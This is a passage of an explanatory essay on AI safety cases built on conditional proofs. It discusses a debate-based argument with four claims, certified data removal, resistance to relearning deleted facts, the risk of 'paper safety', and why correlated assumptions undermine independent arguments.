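A conditional proof can support one step of such an argument. Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a useful model because its central evidence is a theory about training. The agent learns by debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges the result. The developer has to defend four claims:

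1. Training has brought both systems close to their best possible play.
2. Systems that play this well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theory mainly supports the second claim, and the others need separate evidence. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet.

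Similarly, in a safety case for data removal, the theorem would show that the model after removal is close to one retrained without the data, if certain constants are correct. The developer would then need evidence that the constants are correct, that the released model is the certified one, and that a model this close to a retrained one would be safe.

A proof has the advantage of making its assumptions explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a developer's framework because it acknowledges that safety cases require many assumptions but doesn't specify them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that people outside the company look for reasons the argument might fail, and they can start with a list of its assumptions.

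### Extra evidence or false assurance?

A guarantee can add evidence even when its assumptions hold only approximately. Fazel and colleagues used a linearized model to predict how ordinary further training would bring back deleted facts, and chose their edits to resist this. The prediction ignored changes in the features and the way Adam rescales each step, but they then tested the edits under real training with Adam. Across two datasets and three types of model, the return of deleted facts beyond what a retrained model recovered was 46% to 82% lower than with the best existing method for knowledge graphs.

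The opposing worry is that a proof makes people too confident. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A certificate with ε = 1 can encourage this because the number looks precise even if it depends on an unchecked curvature estimate. Confidence should also fall quickly when a proof needs several assumptions. If four assumptions each have an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%.

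Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But an influence estimate and a removal certificate that both assume a nearly linear model are not independent. Both can fail if the features change during training, so the chance that both are wrong could be close to 10%. A test that compares the model with actual retrained models is a much better second argument because it doesn't depend on the linear approximation.
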